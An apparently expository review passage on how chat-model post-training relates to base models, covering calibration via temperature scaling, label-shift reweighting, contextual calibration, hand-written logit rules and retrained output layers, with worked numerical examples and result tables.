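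With chain of thought, even base models were miscalibrated on the mathematics problems, where they were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a GSM8K problem end in the same number and the other 20 scatter. The model's confidence is 60%, but the most common number on GSM8K is almost always right. Chat models that used chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. This is hard to explain with one temperature, because correcting the confidence would require a sharper distribution over answers on GSM8K and a flatter one on OpenMathInstruct-2.

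To test the mechanism directly, the researchers also trained a small set of added parameters on several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how each model's own final answers would be distributed. The models that learned this most accurately were also the best calibrated, as the theory predicts, but the test covers only one model family and one dataset.

The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is more mixed. Luo and colleagues measured ECE after three successive stages of one post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 8B, using medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. It was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after RLVR, so most of the visible increase came from DPO and almost none from RLVR. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every stage of post-training impaired the calibration of Olmo 2, an open model, on trivia questions. These results are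 compatible with the theory, because exam and trivia questions may not resemble the SFT data, but supervised fine-tuning can clearly harm calibration in practice.

Returning to the next-token loss can repair the damage to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports further training of Qwen3 4B Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, on one dataset separately with SFT, DPO and more reinforcement learning. The SFT version reached an ECE of 3.4%. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-tuned models on questions with their correct answers, in one version with an extra loss term that pulls confidence towards accuracy. The ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. Both experiments trained the models on the kind of question used in the test, so neither shows that the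 models became calibrated in general.

### Fitting a temperature to the base model

If the base model is well calibrated and the chat model is not, one can fit the chat model's temperature without knowing a single correct answer. Luo and colleagues developed a method for this called DACA, short for Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment. Let $p$ be the base model's probabilities for the $k$ options of a question, and $z$ the chat model's logits for them. The obvious approach is to choose the temperature that minimises the average of

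$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z/T)\big)$$

over many questions. For a chat model that was merely a sharpened base model, some temperature would bring this to zero. When the researchers tried it, they got chat models that were badly underconfident.

The problem arises on questions where the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the chat model's logits are 4 for A and 0 for B, C and D, so it gives A a probability of 95%. The base model gives 70% to B and 10% to each of the others. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's probability for A, but the top choice among four options can never fall below 25%, which is still above the base model's 10%. Every increase in temperature therefore brings the two distributions closer, and the best temperature is infinite, where the chat model gives each option 25%. This reduces the divergence from 2.71 to 0.45 but removes all the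 information in the chat model's logits.

According to Luo and colleagues, the fitted temperature goes to infinity whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability below $1/k$. That is right for the example but not for every set of logits. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, work out the exact condition. For a single question, the best temperature is finite only if

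$$\sum_i p_i z_i>\frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i$$

which means that the base model must, on balance, favour options to which the chat model gives above-average logits. In the example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1. Now let the chat model's logits be 4, 3, 0 and 0, and let the base model give the options 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%. The models still disagree, and the chat model's choice still has less than 25% in the base model. But the two sides are now 2.9 and 1.75, and the best temperature is about 2.5. When one temperature has to serve many questions, the condition applies to their average. The result is then usually finite, but sharp disagreements pull it up.

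Disagreements between the models would be a problem even if the fit were perfect, because the base model's confidence applies to its own answer. If post-training has corrected a mistake, the low probability the base model gives the new answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. DACA therefore ignores questions on which the models disagree and fits the temperature to the rest. The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, in percent.

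| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 23.68 | 8.60 | 9.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38 | 8.39 | 8.66 |
| Yi 1.5 34B Chat | 16.20 | 9.47 | 8.59 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 12.87 | 7.84 | 8.36 |

Fitting a temperature removed between 39% and 64% of the error, and using the base model to fit it worked about as well as using the correct answers. The comparison somewhat favors DACA because the fit with correct answers used only a small set of questions per subject. More importantly for the hypothesis, the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the table shows the effect of 57 temperatures per model. A single temperature could not have done better on the questions used for fitting.

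DACA also works with a base model from a different company. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B instead, and GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Small base models from Meta and Alibaba reduced it to about 8%. These results suggest that GPT-4o's confidence is too high by a fairly regular factor, which any well-calibrated reference can help to estimate. Because the method works with unrelated base models, its success is not evidence that a chat model is its own base model at another temperature.

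### How often the answers change

*SupportCal* reports how often chat models and their own base models choose different options. The median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Under the strict hypothesis, both rates would be zero. Some of the disagreements may be near-ties that a slightly different prompt would also have flipped. This is especially likely on MathQA, where a model that must answer without any working may be close to guessing. Still, the rates are far above the accuracy changes in the first table, which measure only gains minus losses.

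Discarding this many questions wastes some useful data. When the researchers put disagreements back into the fit, calibration improved until they had restored about half, and then got worse. Their own method keeps every disagreement but weights it. The weight is high if the base model gives the chat model's choice nearly as much probability as its own, and if other base models of similar size also give that choice strong support. Across 12 chat models, this reduced the average ECE on MedMCQA to 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for DACA. The most striking case was Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE fell from 50.4% without correction to 9.2% with DACA and 2.9% with the new weights. The correction is still a temperature, so it did not change any of the model's answers.

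Changing the temperature also cannot reverse a preference for one kind of wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, when answering questions, models preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at the maximum temperature. Training on rewards may well have encouraged this. An open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, answers that expressed certainty 0.8, and answers that expressed doubt −1.9.

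Chat models can also state their confidence as a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, these stated probabilities, after temperature scaling, were generally better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with less than half the ECE. If this were true of all chat models, their token probabilities would be missing information that is still present elsewhere in the model. More recent results do not support that generalization. In the MMLU tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3 8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 16.8%, slightly worse than the 16.4% for its uncorrected token probabilities.

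### Whether one number fits every task

The temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues found was attractive because it worked on three evaluations. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that such a general value is hard to find because a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They propose changing the model's parameters in training so that one adjustment can work for many datasets. The opposite errors on the two mathematics datasets also suggest that a single temperature is unlikely to work for every dataset.

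Even within one dataset, the right correction can depend on the form of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chat models a question with a proposed answer, either in the user's message or as the model's own reply, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models' confidence was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. The answers and their accuracy were the same in both versions, so a temperature that calibrates the model in one version leaves it miscalibrated in the other.

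In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already replaced the single temperature with one that varies by token. They trained a small component to predict each token's temperature from the model's internal features. On three benchmarks, this improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10–50% over earlier methods. A varying temperature is no longer the simplest kind of reweighting, because it depends on the context. It still preserves the ranking of the tokens at each step, so it cannot account for changed answers any better than a fixed temperature can.

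### Calibration without a match

Tan and colleagues use the base model more directly. The chat model writes an answer, the base model reads the question and answer, and the average probability it gives the answer's tokens is the confidence score. This reduced the ECE by 42.9% on average compared with the best alternative that doesn't need correct answers. A second version saves compute by not running the base model. It applies a linear map to the chat model's final internal state to approximate the base model's, then uses the base model's output layer. This reduced the ECE by 35.3%, but the map has about 17 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with one for a temperature.

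Their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct allow a comparison between the base model's confidence in an answer and the confidence that a fitted temperature produces. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Questions | Chat model alone | Scored by the base model | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
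| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the two corrections did about equally well. On the other three datasets, the base model's scores were far from calibrated, and the temperature correction did much better. The temperature that calibrates the chat model on those datasets must give it a confidence quite different from the base model's in the same answers. A correction can therefore recalibrate a chat model without undoing what post-training did.

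The ECE does not measure this difference, because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, not with another model's outputs. Xiao and colleagues give an extreme case: a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. Two useful models can also have a perfect score and give very different answers. Suppose each answers 100 two-option questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right, but they make their mistakes on different questions. Both have an ECE of zero, but they disagree on 60 of the 100 answers, and no temperature would turn one into the other.

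## Fixed weights for each token: the comparison with label shift

Unlike a temperature, a fixed weight for each token can change which token is most probable, as post-training often does. Fixed weights correct exactly for what statisticians call label shift, where some classes become more common and others rarer, but the members of each class look the same as before. If preference tuning mainly made certain tokens more common, fixed weights might turn a base model into something close to a chat model.

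### Why a change in frequency calls for fixed weights

The usual example is an outbreak of a disease. Let $x$ be a patient's symptoms or test result and $y$ the diagnosis, and write $p$ for probabilities before the outbreak and $q$ for probabilities during it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},\qquad q(y\mid x)=\frac{q(x\mid y)\,q(y)}{q(x)}$$

The outbreak changes how many people are ill, so $q(y)$ differs from $p(y)$. It does not change what the illness looks like, so $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

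$$q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The last factor is the same for every diagnosis, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The weight for each diagnosis is therefore its new frequency divided by its old one, whatever the symptoms.

Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. An outbreak then raises the share of sick patients to 10%. Each label's weight is its new share divided by its old share, which is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for "sick" and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 for "healthy".

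| Test result | Chance of disease before | Chance of disease during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13.9% | 64.0% |
| Negative | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The log-odds of disease rise by 2.40 in both rows. A patient with a positive test is now more likely to be sick than healthy, so the best diagnosis has changed.

Adding such offsets to a classifier's logits is called logit adjustment. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some things appear in web images far more often than others, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was 78.0% for common classes but 57.2% for rare ones. The researchers couldn't count the classes in CLIP's training data, so they estimated the class frequencies from its outputs on labelled images and subtracted the logarithms of these estimates from the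 logits. Combining the adjusted model with a fine-tuned model, corrected in the same way, raised accuracy by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Estimating the new frequencies

During a real outbreak, the new share of sick patients is unknown because nobody has diagnosed them yet. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates it from the classifier's outputs with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts from the old frequencies and reweights each new patient's probabilities. It then takes the average probability of disease as the new estimate and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

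In the example, 12.5% of tests are positive during the outbreak, up from 5.75% before. The first average is 1.9% because the algorithm starts with the old weights. The next two are 3.3% and 5.1%, and the estimates keep rising towards the true value of 10%.

Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each, then varied the mix in the test data. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%. Correcting the network's outputs with this estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true share raised it to 94.0%. When the mix had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

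An alternative uses the classifier's known error rates. If $s$ is the share of sick patients, the share of positive tests must be $0.8s+0.05(1-s)$. Setting this equal to 12.5% gives $s=10\%$ directly. With many classes, the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and the calculation becomes a system of linear equations. This method was already standard when Saerens and colleagues compared it with EM. It was less accurate in their test, where it gave an estimate of 18.1% and EM gave 14.7%.

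*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) revived the idea as black-box shift estimation and proved that its estimates converge to the true weights. The method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated or absent, as long as the classifier can tell the classes apart to some extent. Every class in the new data must also have occurred in the old data. The bound on the error grows with the size of the weights, so large changes in frequency are harder to estimate.

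EM does need good probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues simulated a severe label shift on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and measured the squared error of the estimated weights. With 8,000 images, EM's median error was 0.0080 on the classifier's raw probabilities and 0.0069 after temperature scaling. After calibration with a temperature and offsets, it fell to 0.0002, while the best methods based on a confusion matrix stayed near 0.0009. Those methods still did better in a few settings with mild shifts and many classes. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that EM cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, a risk that Saerens and colleagues had mentioned.

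### Correcting a prompt's bias

Language models show a similar bias when people use them as classifiers. A user can give GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a few film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", add a new review, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice and order of four examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words common in pre-training data. On a task with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

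Their remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the review with a string with no content, such as "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 then gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although neither label fit better. The method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". A review that originally scored 60% positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". This is the label-shift formula, with the probabilities for "N/A" as the old frequencies and equal shares as the new ones. Contextual calibration improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

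For tasks with free-form answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected the probabilities of all of GPT-3's roughly 50,000 tokens, but only at the first position, because the rest of the answer was nearly certain once the first token was chosen. Subtracting the content-free probabilities worked better than dividing by them, so a fixed multiplier was not the best correction even at this one position. The weights are also fixed only within one prompt, and must be recomputed when the examples or their order change.

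The subject of the text can create a bias too. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested the open model GPT-J on labeling tweets as "hate" or "neutral". Random English words produced no preference, but random words from the tweets produced 95% "hate". The paper's method, domain-context calibration, therefore estimates the bias from 20 strings of random words taken from the task's own texts. Across 24 datasets, it raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels.

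The gains were largest where the subject matter biased the model most. On three sets of tweets of this kind, the average macro-F1 was:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 after instruction tuning | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Post-training had improved the model's answers but left a bias that fixed weights could partly remove. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) studied label bias more widely, testing five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly accuracy was spread over the labels. They also computed a bias score, which measures how far each label's average probability is from an equal share, with each true label given equal weight in the average. A model that averages 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no" has a bias score of 0.10.

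Instruction tuning raised accuracy and made it more even, but it often worsened the bias score. A lower temperature would strengthen any preference for one label, which could explain part of the worse score, but it could not have made accuracy more even. Reif and Schwartz did not test whether one temperature and one offset per label would reproduce both changes.

When they tested the existing corrections, contextual calibration made the tuned models' bias substantially worse, and domain-context calibration mostly failed when the prompt contained eight or more examples. They suspected this was because strings such as "N/A" are too unlike the instruction-tuning data. The correction worked much better with 8 or 16 examples when they estimated the bias from the prompt's own examples, leaving out one at a time. Fixed weights can help a tuned model if the estimate comes from realistic inputs, although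 accuracy remained uneven on some tasks.

### Tokens as classes

No published work appears to treat preference tuning as label shift, so the comparison is an analogy, not an established theory. The closest work, *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is about adapting a model to a particular kind of text. It treats each token as a class and mentions label shift as one way a company's texts can differ from a model's training data. Its method uses a second, smaller model to compute new weights at every step from the preceding text, so the weights are not fixed.

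They tried this on CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence from a few given words, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.06 on its own, 0.15 with a learned temperature for each input and 0.27 with the computed weights. Reweighting tokens can therefore achieve more than a temperature, but this result does not show how much of the gain fixed weights would have kept.

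Let $y$ be the next token and $x$ all the text before it. Preference tuning plausibly makes some tokens more common, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer, the hyphens and numbers that mark list items, and the token that ends the answer. Under label shift, each of these would appear more often but after the same kinds of text as before. The new frequencies would be easy to find by counting the tokens in a chat model's answers.

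Reweighting could work well for the end-of-answer token. Suppose the base model gives it a probability of 10% after a complete answer and 0.01% in the middle of a sentence. A weight of 20 raises these to 69% and 0.2%. The reweighted model would stop much sooner, but still mostly in sensible places, because the base model already gives the token a much higher probability after a complete answer. The weight can't be calculated this way if the chat template uses a special end token that never occurred in pre-training, because there is no old frequency to divide by.

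The analogy is also doubtful for more basic reasons. As Lipton and colleagues explain, label shift suits predicting causes from effects, such as diseases from symptoms. For predicting effects from causes, the natural assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. A prompt is more like a cause of the answer than an effect of it. But covariate shift doesn't describe preference tuning either, because the training is meant to change the answers to a given prompt.

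In an outbreak, the mix of patients changes along with the frequency of the disease, which is why the share of positive tests rose from 5.75% to 12.5%. Preference tuning, by contrast, can change the answers while the prompts stay the same. With only two possible opening tokens, this would fit label shift only if the prompt gave no information about which token comes next. We can still fit fixed weights to a chat model, but Bayes' rule no longer guarantees that they are correct or that they equal the ratios of new to old frequencies.

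Weights that are correct for a single step may not give whole sequences the right distribution. *AdaPCLA* (2026) notes this limitation for a system that generates synthetic medical records one code at a time and derives a fixed offset for each code from the change in its frequency. In text, if a weight makes "Sure" a common opening, the base model must then continue many answers that begin with "Sure", and the frequencies of later tokens change even if their own weights are 1.

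### Why refusal needs more than a fixed weight

Training a model to refuse harmful requests requires a change that depends on the prompt. Suppose a base model opens its answer with "Sorry" 2% of the time when a request is harmful and 1% of the time when it is harmless. Developers want to raise the rate to 95% for harmful requests and leave it unchanged for harmless ones.

To raise the probability of "Sorry" from 2% to 95% on harmful requests, its odds must rise from 0.0204 to 19, which takes a weight of 931. The same weight raises the odds on harmless requests from 0.0101 to 9.4, so the model would refuse about 90% of them. Setting the weights by the ratio of overall frequencies, as the label-shift formula does, does not help. If half of all requests are harmful, "Sorry" should open 48% of answers overall, up from 1.5%, so the formula gives a weight of 32 for "Sorry" and 0.53 for everything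 else.

| | "Sorry" on harmful requests | "Sorry" on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% |
| Weight of 931 | 95% | 90% |
| Weights from overall frequencies | 55% | 38% |
| Intended result | 95% | 1% |

The weights from overall frequencies produce almost the right number of refusals, 47% of requests, but for the wrong requests. No other fixed weight would separate the requests better. In the base model, the odds of "Sorry" are about twice as high for a harmful request as for a harmless one. A fixed weight multiplies both odds by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, but the intended result requires a ratio of about 1,900.

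A weight this large would also cause problems later in the answer. Wherever the base model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.1%, a weight of 931 would raise it to 48%. Developers could avoid this by applying the weight only to the first token, but the weight would then depend on position and no longer be fixed.

Adding a temperature gives a second number to adjust. If "Sorry" and one other token were the only possible openings, a temperature of 0.093 and a suitable offset would produce exactly 95% and 1%. But the temperature would also apply to every other choice, turning a 60% preference between two words into 99%. Vector scaling could sharpen only the logit of "Sorry", but it would still have to magnify a small difference in the base model, and any errors in it, more than tenfold.

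The result depends on how well the base model already separates the two kinds of request. If it opened with "Sorry" on 20% of harmful requests and 0.01% of harmless ones, a fixed weight of 76 would raise those rates to 95% and 0.8%, which is close to what the developers want. But a fixed weight multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by the same factor for every request, so it can't increase the ratio between the odds for harmful and harmless requests. With the original 2% and 1%, the weight has to depend on the request, about 931 for a harmful one and 1 for a harmless one, and choosing between them requires reading the request.

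## Weights that depend on context: three rules and a retrained output layer

When weights can depend on the context, the complexity of the rule for computing them matters. Published methods range from a page of code to a pair of smaller language models.

### Three hand-written rules

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned the base model Llama 2 7B into a rough assistant without training it. They wrote three rules that give each token a score at every step and added the scores to the model's logits. A score of $s$ multiplies a token's probability by $e^s$ before rescaling.

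One rule changes 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The exclamation mark and six formatting tokens, such as list markers and the line break, each get a score of 1, which makes them 2.7 times as likely before rescaling. Eight other tokens get penalties of 3 to 6. Some are symbols that the base model tended to copy from the chat template. Others are words such as "I", "We" and "should", which it tended to use when it refused a request without good reason. These are fixed token weights like those in the previous section.

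The other two rules depend on the context only in simple ways. The score of the end-of-answer token starts at zero and rises by 0.06 with each token of the answer, so its weight is 20 after 50 tokens, about 400 after 100 and about 160,000 after 200. If the base model gives this token a probability of 0.01% in the middle of a sentence, the rule raises it to 0.2% after 50 tokens and to 94% after 200. Every answer ended within 250 tokens. The last rule discourages repetition by subtracting 1.5 from the logit of every token that has already appeared, which cuts its weight to 0.22. In the published code, the penalty also applies to tokens in the user's question.

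Hewitt and colleagues chose the scores by hand, using 56 instructions set aside for this purpose. They then used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two answers, with a correction for length. They compared the base model with the three rules against the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on the 1,030 examples of the LIMA dataset. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

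| Rules in use | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except the end-of-answer rule | 10.4% |
| All except the repetition penalty | 14.3% |
| All except the 15 fixed changes | 16.3% |

Removing a single rule lowered the win rate by 8 to 14 points. The three losses add up to 32 points, but the total gain was only 22, so the rules must partly depend on each other. Nearly two thirds of the gain remained without the fixed changes. Hewitt and colleagues did not report a win rate for the fixed changes alone.

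The answers were coherent but often missed the point. When a user asked how to play kickball, the model compared it to baseball and explained that players use their feet and run around the bases. When asked how US states got their names, it gave general facts about the country's size and first European settlers. When asked to name actors who started on Broadway, it listed stage and film productions. Hewitt and colleagues did not pick these three examples for their quality, and they report that many other answers were more reasonable.

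None of the rules depends on the meaning of the user's message, so any fit between question and answer must come from the base model. This supports the idea that much of instruction following is already present in the base model. However, Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2's pre-training data included examples of instructions with answers. They also used greedy decoding, which often makes base models repeat themselves, so the repetition penalty may partly correct a problem with the decoding method. The opponent was also a fairly weak assistant, and it still won about three quarters of the comparisons.

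The rules also do nothing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If anything, the penalties on "I" and "We" discourage refusals of both.

### Why a new output layer amounts to matrix scaling

The network already computes information about what the user asked, and a rule for the weights can use it. By its last layer, Llama 2 7B has turned the text so far into a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers, its internal state. The output layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the logit of token $i$ is the product of its row with the state, $z_i=W_i\cdot h$. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze the rest of the base model and trained only a change $\Delta$ to this matrix. The new logit is $(W_i+\Delta_i)\cdot h$, so the weight on token $i$ is

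$$w_i=e^{\Delta_i\cdot h}$$

This weight can differ greatly between contexts. The base model described earlier needed a weight of about 931 on "Sorry" for harmful requests and about 1 for harmless ones. If some weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers equals 1 after a harmful request and 0 after a harmless one, adding 6.84 times its coefficients to the row for "Sorry" gives weights of about 930 and 1. The base model's internal state must therefore contain information about whether a request is harmful in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, though the model need not have used this information in its own answers.

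Matrix scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $Mz+b$. Leave out the offsets $b$, since Llama 2's output layer has none. Because $z=Wh$, any matrix $M$ gives

$$Mz=(MW)\,h$$

so scaling the logits has the same effect as installing the output layer $MW$. The reverse also holds if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, as one would expect in a matrix with far more rows than columns. The state can then be recovered from the logits, and for any new output layer $W'$ the matrix

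$$M=W'(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

turns the old logits into the new ones.

Suppose the state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the logits of tokens A, B and C are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$. If a new output layer changes C's logit to $h_1-h_2$, someone who sees only the original logits can make the same change by replacing C's logit with A's minus B's.

| State | Old logits (A, B, C) | New logits (A, B, C) | Weight on C |
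|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.14 |
| (1, −2) | 1, −2, −1 | 1, −2, 3 | 55 |

The same change to the layer makes C less likely in one context and much more likely in the other.

With 32,000 tokens, $M$ has about a billion entries. But the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, so the 131 million numbers in the output layer are enough to express every change $M$ can make.

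Chen and colleagues had much more information to fit than Guo and colleagues, whose matrix scaling failed on a small set of labelled images. They ran both models on about 3,100 questions and trained the new layer to minimise the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token probabilities to the layer's own. Each position in each answer therefore supplied a target probability for each of the 32,000 tokens.

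### How close the new layer comes to the chat model

Chen and colleagues drew separate training and test questions from the same four datasets: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ToxiGen (prompts that may elicit toxic text) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. The AdvBench score is the share of answers that a GPT model gave the worst rating for harm. In the rows marked "with a prompt", the base model received the fixed instructions and example answers that Lin and colleagues designed for base models.

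| Model | GSM8K | Toxicity | Harmful answers | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| with a prompt | 0.049 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| with a new output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| with a prompt | 0.177 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| with a new output layer | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
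| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The new output layer removed toxic and harmful answers as completely as the chat model's training did. But a prompt did almost as well, so these two tests are not very demanding. Neither counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. The results still show that the base model's internal state contains enough information to avoid harmful answers on requests of this kind.

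On GSM8K, the new layer achieved 53% of the chat model's improvement at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, it achieved 94% and 67%. The TruthfulQA test set had only 100 questions, so the two-point gap from the chat model at 7B could easily be chance, but the 16-point gap at 13B is less likely to be.

Results were similar for other model families, but with less improvement in mathematics. For Mistral 7B, the new layer raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.224 to 0.277, about a quarter of the chat model's improvement to 0.440. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised accuracy from 0.638 to 0.670, or 38% of the chat model's improvement to 0.723. On TruthfulQA, both models gained about three quarters of the chat model's improvement. With the new layer, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 12% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 6% for its chat version and 92% for the base model.

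A temperature and a separate scale for each logit are both special cases of matrix scaling, so neither could bring the base model closer to the chat model, in KL divergence on the training data, than the best new output layer could. A lower divergence doesn't guarantee more correct answers, but a temperature is unlikely to recover the missing accuracy in mathematics when a new output layer with 131 million parameters did not.

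Chen and colleagues also measured the divergence at each position in the answer. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, where the new layer reduced the divergence almost to zero. Some divergence remained later in the answer.

### The bakery problem

One GSM8K question illustrates what the new layer recovers. Toula buys three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The task is to find the total cost, which is 204 + 160 + 330 = 694 dollars.

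The base model wrote headings such as "Solution" and "Hints", as a textbook might, and added the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities, getting \$203. The chat model began "To find the total cost", worked out the cost of each kind of pastry in a numbered list, and reached \$694. With the new output layer, the base model also began with "To find the total cost". It calculated all three products correctly but added them incorrectly, writing 204 + 160 + 330 = 894.

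The new layer had changed many earlier tokens, including the opening, but it did not change this digit. When Chen and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's answer up to the same point, its top choice was "8", while the chat model chose "6". They conclude that adding the numbers requires the network to combine several earlier tokens, which changing the last matrix cannot make it do.

A single wrong digit is weak evidence, since the same model had just done three multiplications correctly. Another of their examples fits the explanation better. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question asks for his weekly total, which is 540 metres. The model with the new layer wrote out tidy reasoning but left out the second "three times" and answered 180. The base model had also answered 180, in a messier form.

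The new format alone can also produce a correct answer. In a third problem, an alarm rings four times, then three times as long, then half as long as that. The base model wrote a series of pointless additions and failed to solve it. With the new layer, it worked step by step and got 4 + 12 + 6 = 22, as the chat model did. Part of the improvement on GSM8K may therefore come from abilities that the base model already had but rarely used because it did not write out its steps.

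### Whether a new output layer counts as simple

Chen and colleagues define "superficial knowledge" as what post-training can achieve by restyling tokens, without changing how the network relates them to each other. They measure it by retraining the output layer. By this definition, most of Llama 2's gain in safety was superficial. The definition is open to challenge because the retrained layer isn't small or limited to style.

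The retrained output layer takes up 262 megabytes at 16 bits per number, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' rules contain only 17 adjustable numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of the program that adapts a model. For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, they reached their best GSM8K accuracy with a program of well under a megabyte.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B. This is the nearest thing to a replication on a newer model, although they trained the layer on examples of each task instead of having it imitate a chat model. The retrained layer gave neither a short program nor high accuracy on GSM8K, and the results for translation and instruction following were similar. Its low accuracy agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer is not enough for mathematics. Chen and colleagues take the shortfall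 as a sign that post-training adds something deeper. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that other methods adapt the same model more accurately with much less information, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear map can extract.

The objection about style concerns the layer's input, the internal state, which summarises all the text so far, including what the user wrote. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token, even after training. In principle, then, the state contains the whole prompt, and a sufficiently complicated function of it could compute any weights. The experiment is informative only because the new layer is linear and so can use only information that is easy to extract.

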